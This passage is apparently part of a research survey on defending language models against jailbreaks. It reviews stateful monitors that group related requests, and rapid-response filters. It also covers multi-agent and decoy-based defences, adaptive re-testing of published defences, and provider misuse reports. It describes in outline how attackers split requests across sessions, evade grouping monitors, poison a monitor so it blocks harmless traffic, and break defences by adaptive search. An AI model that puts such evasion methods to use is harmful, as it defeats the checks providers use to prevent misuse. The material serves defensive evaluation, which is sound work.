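An attacker who searches for a jailbreak is easier to spot than one who divides a request, because the attempts resemble one another. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues discovered this by accident when six people, knowing fully how their monitor worked, attacked it for two months and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but hardly more often as a single conversation grew beyond a few thousand tokens.

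*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) then tested the same design against automated searches. The tests used 35 HarmBench requests and two single-attacker methods: PAIR, with 9,600 queries per request, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, with up to 250,000. An attack counted as successful if the defence let the harmful prompt through, whether or not a model would have answered it. Grouping reduced the success rate from 80% to 9% for PAIR and from 77% to 0% for Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

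The researchers then adapted both attacks so that some versions kept their messages from forming a recognisable group and others misled the model that reviews the groups. These versions succeeded on 97–100% of the requests, a higher rate than the original attacks achieved without grouping in place. A third attack caused the defence to block groups of harmless requests. With 250 messages, or 0.1% of the traffic, it raised the share of harmless requests blocked by 5.2 percentage points. Even without this attack, grouping blocked 3.5% of harmless traffic, ten times as much as judging each message alone.

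The defender in this test had no account data, whereas a real provider can ban accounts that set off too many flags. An attacker could replace them, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that each new account takes effort and perhaps a new means of payment, and that switching accounts rapidly may also look suspicious. Nobody has yet tested this kind of monitoring against a team such as X-Teaming, whose deliberately varied plans might make its messages harder to group.

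### Learning from the attacks that got through

Once a provider has found a jailbreak, it can try to block all attacks of the same type. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They took one successful example of each of six types of attack, including PAIR and Crescendo, and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a prompt filter on the variants together with harmless prompts.

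The filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of those attacks, such as ones with the text in a different code, the factor was more than 15. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter was trained only on the original examples and 1.3% of the time when it was also trained on the variants.

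Those altered versions were fixed in advance, so no attacker could learn from the new filter's blocks and adapt, as an agent like *RedDarwin*'s could. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that rapid response comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm, and say it works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period.

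No direct follow-up to this experiment seems to have tested the method on current models, but developers do patch their products after finding jailbreaks. For example, Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier 19 days after the US government restricted it. That roughly indicates how long a serious repair takes, although the decision to restore access was not purely technical.

### What providers have reported

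Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans in that period. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The two figures cannot be compared, because a network may contain many accounts. Neither figure measures how much misuse went unnoticed or how long the accounts were active before the ban.

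Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one case, of distillation (training a model on another model's answers), involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Stronger safeguards may have put attackers off, but Fable 5 was also available for less than three months of the period.

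OpenAI found that people mostly used AI to speed up old methods. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in to social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some attackers use different companies' models for different stages of their work, so each provider may see only part of it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues cite a November 2025 report from Google's threat intelligence group, along with reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, as evidence that attackers already spread their misuse out.

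The case closest to a multi-agent attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets. Software outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The agents divided up a cyberattack and hid its purpose, but they did not search for a jailbreak by trying, scoring and revising prompts, as PAIR and X-Teaming do. None of the other cases described here shows a group of agents doing so either.

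### Privacy, and models that nobody can watch

Better monitoring means providers read and keep more of what people write. In the first worked example, reviewers would open about 10,000 harmless conversations to find 90 attacks. Flagged conversations can also be extremely sensitive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that when the company investigated a scam network in Southeast Asia, some of the chats referred to the apparent detention and escape attempts of people whom traffickers had forced to work there.

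Slow attacks worsen the conflict, because a provider can link requests made months apart only if it has kept the first one. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching stored queries for any that might serve the same purpose, but leaves privacy and storage time as separate questions. Magnet's record could be less intrusive, since a row of ones and zeros reveals less than a full transcript. But it still lists the dangerous things a person may have learned, and it could be wrong.

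Linking accounts can reduce users' anonymity. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that providers could adopt the identity checks that banks use. These checks would make disposable accounts more expensive, but they would also end anonymous use for people with good reasons to want it. The case for them is strongest for subjects such as biological weapons, where a missed attack could do the most damage and few ordinary users would need to identify themselves.

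Developers cannot monitor a model that attackers download and run on their own computers. They see no messages and have no account to ban, and modest further training can remove the model's refusals. Downloadable models also weaken the monitoring of commercial ones, because an attacker can run the planner, the judge and the model that combines the answers on their own computer. The provider then sees only the messages sent to the target.

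## Do defences built from several agents withstand an attacker who adapts?

Since 2024, researchers have built defences that divide the work among several agents. Typically, one agent works out what the user wants, another checks the model's answer, and a third decides whether to release it. Researchers report large drops in attack success, but nearly all their tests used attacks prepared in advance without knowledge of the defence. Nobody seems to have tested one of these systems against a group of cooperating attack agents such as X-Teaming.

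Using several checkers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of three missed 10% of harmful answers, and their misses were independent, only 0.1³ = 0.1% would get past all three. But the checkers are usually one model with different instructions, so they tend to miss the same answers. Some designs also put them in a chain, where the last agent relies on what the others wrote, so an early mistake can affect the verdict.

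### AutoDefense and its reproduction

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, built an early and much-copied system of this kind. It reads only the model's answer and never the user's prompt, so the attacker's wording cannot mislead it directly. A coordinator takes each answer through three agents:

1. An intention analyser describes what the answer is for.
2. A prompt analyser guesses the plain question behind it, in the hope that a bluntly worded question will set off the agents' own refusal training.
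3. A judge reads both and either releases the answer or replaces it with a refusal.

The attack on GPT-3.5 used one fixed, hand-written template, applied to 390 harmful questions, with five answers to each. It succeeded 55.7% of the time with no defence, 21.3% with Llama Guard and 7.95% with three agents running on Llama-2-13B. A single agent that went through the same steps reduced the rate to 9.4%, so most of the improvement came from the steps rather than from using several agents.

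Zeng and colleagues tried nine models as the agents. Using three agents instead of one reduced both attack success and false alarms (ordinary answers that the system blocked) for only two of them. For the other seven, one error rate fell and the other rose. With GPT-3.5, attack success rose from 7.4% to 14.0%, while false alarms fell from 4.4% to 1.0%. With Llama-2-7B, attack success fell from 10.9% to 3.1%, but false alarms rose from 17.2% to 37.3%.

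Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in June 2025 to see how newer models would affect the results. However, they still used GPT-3.5 for both the target and the agents, and used the newer GPT-4.1 only as the reference judge. They tested the original template and two more from a public collection, again with 390 questions each.

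| Attack template | Harmful answers released: one agent / three agents | Harmless answers blocked: one agent / three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 / 41 of 190 | 27 / 2 of 200 |
| First public template | 5 / 31 of 116 | 200 / 3 of 274 |
| Second public template | 6 / 139 of 215 | 110 / 19 of 175 |

With all three templates the paper tested, several agents released more of the harmful answers than one agent did. On the second public template, three agents released 65% of them and one agent released 3%. The paper's abstract concludes that several agents improve resistance to jailbreaks, especially by reducing false negatives, but the paper uses "false negative" to mean a harmless answer that the system blocked.

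Even the fall in false alarms is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare, because the "harmless" answers were also replies to jailbreak prompts, and some were plain refusals. Wit and Pang suspect that the agents lose their view of the whole when the task is split. They also found cases where the reference label is debatable. For example, GPT-4.1 labelled a list of programming languages common in malware as harmful, while the setups with one, two and three agents all classified it as factual.

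### Decoys instead of refusals

An automated attacker can learn from a refusal that its last message failed. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a defence that tries to mislead the attacker instead. One agent stalls with vague replies, a second writes decoy answers that look like progress but contain nothing useful, a third keeps a record of the attack, and a coordinator adjusts the mixture as the conversation goes on.

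Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoopGuard*, a later paper from largely the same team, keeps this division into three specialised agents and a coordinator and adds an explicit memory. After message t, the system's suspicion is

S_t = σ(Σ λ^(t−k) × F(x_k)), summed over all messages k up to t.

F scores one message, σ maps the total to a fixed range, and λ, which is below 1, makes older messages count less. If λ were 0.8, a message from five turns ago would carry about a third of the weight of a new one. The memory also stores earlier decoys so that new ones do not contradict them.

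Decoys could in principle hinder an attacker like X-Teaming, because replies that consistently scored in the middle would lead it to continue a failing conversation until it ran out of turns. But a judge that checks for specific detail should give decoys low scores. Neither paper tested this kind of attacker.

HoneyTrap was tested with 100 prepared attack conversations on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by 2026. Li and colleagues report that it cut attack success by an average of 68.77% compared with four earlier defences. Compared with only the best of the four on each model, the average cut is about 49%, and on two of the models the difference is just two or three conversations. Based on their breakdown by attack type, 6 of the 100 attacks on GPT-4 succeeded against HoneyTrap and 8 against GoalPriority, which just instructs the model to put safety before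 helpfulness. On GPT-3.5 the counts are 6 and 9. HoneyTrap did clearly better on Gemini, where 10 attacks succeeded against it and 25 against the best rival.

The ranking also depends on who judges. In a cross-check by a DeepSeek model, attacks succeeded 7% of the time against HoneyTrap and 2% against Self-Reminder, which adds a short safety reminder to the prompt. Human judges put the rates at 6% and 5%. HoneyTrap misled attackers far more often than the other defences under every judge, but the other defences were not designed to mislead attackers.

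CoopGuard was tested on newer models and with a much larger prepared set of 5,200 adversarial prompts of eight types, arranged in sequences that escalate over several rounds. It reportedly reduced attack success by 78.9% compared with earlier defences, but this is a relative reduction, and most of those defences already let few attacks through.

| Target | CoopGuard | Best of five earlier defences | Relative cut |
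|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 2.8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0% | 6.8% | 12% |

The best earlier defence was GoalPriority on the first two models and Self-Reminder on the third. So on two of the three targets, four agents running on GPT-4 barely outperformed a few sentences of instructions. Neither paper compared its system with AutoDefense or a safeguard classifier.

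Li and colleagues also report results for PAIR, the only attack in either paper that normally adapts to the target's answers. It succeeded against CoopGuard 5% of the time with GPT-3.5, 11% with GPT-4 and 16% with Gemini 2 Flash. Those rates are hard to interpret without the undefended rates or the query budget. Li and colleagues also do not state whether PAIR could adapt to the defended system's answers or only supplied finished prompts.

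Decoys can also mislead harmless users. A nurse who asks about an overdose may rely on a plausible but empty answer, whereas a nurse who gets a mistaken refusal knows the question went unanswered and can rephrase or look elsewhere. Both papers score the quality of answers in harmless conversations, but neither reports how often harmless users received decoys.

### A defence that writes its own rules

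*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, August 2026) proposes a system that learns from the attacks that beat it. One agent labels the disguise a request uses, if any, and retrieves up to two matching rules from memory. Another chooses between answering, a mild refusal and a firm one, and a third writes the reply. A fourth rates the reply for harm from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or more, the fourth agent writes a new rule about the disguise rather than the subject, so that the rule can protect against the same disguise in any other request.

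Hu and Hooi started their system with an empty memory and sent it the 520 AdvBench requests in four families of disguise, one family at a time. The targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Across the twelve combinations of model and disguise, attack success ranged from 5.1% to 58.0% without a defence, from 3.3% to 18.3% with AutoDefense, and from 0.1% to 3.5% with the new system. The smallest figures are odd, because 0.1% of 520 requests is about half a request, and the system cannot learn a rule until its own judge has rated an attack successful.

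Most of the learning happened within the first 20 requests of each family. The setting was easy because every request in the stream used the same kind of disguise. In real traffic, attacks would be rare and mixed, and each new trick would work at least once before there was a rule against it.

The memory may not be what makes the difference. AegisLLM, an earlier system that coordinates several model instances but keeps no memory between requests, held the same four families to between 1% and 4% on Qwen, compared with 0.4% to 3.5% for the new system.

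The system refused 3.6% of XSTest's harmless questions with an empty memory and 9.6% with a full one, although the abstract says the growing memory does not make it refuse more harmless requests. Hu and Hooi blame the agent that labels requests, which mistakes some of these questions for attacks. They also write that their system withstood an adaptive attack designed to avoid triggering the rules, but they give no figures. They did not test multi-turn attacks.

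| Defence | Who attacked it | Added time or cost | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDefense | one fixed template | 6.95 seconds per answer with three agents, 2.81 with one | 6.8% of ordinary answers blocked, 9.2% with one agent |
| HoneyTrap | prepared conversations, plus prepared single prompts | 1.2–1.5 seconds per exchange, and about a fifth fewer answers per second than GPT-4 | answer quality scored 7.1–8.4, with no undefended comparison |
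| CoopGuard | prepared sequences of prompts, plus PAIR and three other single-turn attacks | several GPT-4 calls per message; no timing reported | completeness score down by 0.8 on each model, for example from 8.36 to 7.56 on GPT-5 |
| Hu and Hooi | four prepared families of disguise | about 3.1 times the model calls and 1.4 times the delay | exam scores down by at most 2.3 points, but more refusals on XSTest |

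In the test that the HoneyTrap paper calls "adaptive", the attacker does not respond to anything the defence does. The test uses prompts written beforehand, each containing a whole attack in one message.

### Twelve defences, tested again

An attacker who adapts to a defence can change the result completely. A team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind re-tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). For each defence, they chose the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted them to it, using generous computing power. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which drew more than 500 people. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and the researchers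 checked the successes by hand.

Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection. The two that target jailbreaks did no better. RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, failed 98% of the time on HarmBench requests, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, failed every time.

None of the twelve defences is a team of agents, so the study does not show that HoneyTrap or CoopGuard would fail in the same way, but it does show that their published figures prove little. Both papers used RPO for comparison, and on CoopGuard's prepared prompts it let through only 7.8% of attacks on GPT-5. Adaptive attackers can break RPO almost every time. The two results come from different target models, so they are not directly comparable, but they still make a score of 1.1% on the same prepared prompts weak evidence of safety.

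The study also gives some idea of how much it helps an attacker to know how the defence works. MELON, a prompt-injection defence, runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions. With Llama-3.3-70B as the target, an automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about this design and 95% of the time when given all of it.

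People and an automated search attempted the same 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, and the people together broke all of them. The comparison somewhat favours people, because up to several hundred tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did. Testing with automated attacks alone is therefore not sufficient, even when the attacks adapt.

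### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

Defenders can argue that a breakable safeguard is still useful if it makes each jailbreak slower or more expensive, because some attackers will give up and others will attract attention. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this question aside and asked whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware offers no real security.

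Their data still provide some evidence about cost. The table gives their results for the automated search against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, while PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers.

| Defence | Scenarios broken | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% |
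| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard increased the median number of queries needed for a successful attack the most, from 13 to 46, but a program can easily send 46 queries. The protected system also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they slightly understate how many queries an attacker needs.

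Human attackers needed more attempts per success in some cases. In the one scenario where the contest tested MELON, the share of submissions that worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, so each success took roughly 28 times as many submissions. Against GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

If every attempt succeeded at the rates measured with CoopGuard's prepared prompts, an attacker targeting GPT-5 would need an average of about 91 attempts per success against the multi-agent defence CoopGuard, compared with 33 against GoalPriority. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the averages would be 38 and 36. An attacker who adapted would presumably need fewer attempts in every case.

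Forcing an attacker to send more queries helps most when the provider also monitors accounts, because each extra query is another chance to flag the account. HoneyTrap uses the number of tokens an attacker consumes as one measure of success and reports a 149% increase over earlier defences. However, it measured this with prepared conversations, whereas a real attacker could recognise the decoys and leave.

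### What a fair test needs

These studies suggest four conditions that a test of a multi-agent defence should meet.

- The attacker should know how the defence works and be free to adapt to it, as in the MELON test. For the systems described here, that means an attacker who expects decoys, or who knows that a memory of rules exists. Such an attacker might also try to fill the memory with rules that block harmless requests, as researchers have done to a monitor that groups similar conversations. At least one attacker should have played no part in building the defence, unlike GPT-Red in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6.
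- The study should state the budget on both sides. The attacker's budget covers messages, restarts and accounts. The defender's covers model calls and delay, and the comparison should include a single agent with the same number of calls. AutoDefense's three agents beat one by only 1.5 percentage points, and took two and a half times as long.
- Several judges should score the answers, including people who know the subject well enough to tell a decoy from real help. With a single judge, HoneyTrap looks better than a one-line reminder; with others it looks slightly worse.
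- Harmless traffic should include questions that sound dangerous. Hu and Hooi's system hardly changed its exam scores while its refusals on XSTest nearly tripled, so exam questions alone would have hidden the problem. For a deceptive defence, the test should also count how many harmless users receive decoys.

The test also has to be large enough. Researchers would need about 2,500 conversations per defence, with a separate sample for each, to reliably tell an attack success rate of 6% from one of 8%, but the HoneyTrap tests had 100.

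### Open contests

Public contests meet the first condition better than most papers do, because the attackers are independent and learn as they go. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a site where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the opening contest, which offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios every week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Fortune).

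The Arena contest is about indirect prompt injection, so its results will not measure jailbreaks directly. Its rules also require a person to operate each agent under test and bar anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the contest does not test attackers that run unattended.

Contests can also show change over time. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the Arena opened in September 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. He says that models have become substantially more robust since then, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. A contest that nobody wins is therefore reassuring only if enough capable people entered.

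Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers first try to break their own defences, then release them in a form that outsiders can easily attack. None of the four multi-agent defences appears to have gone through an open contest.
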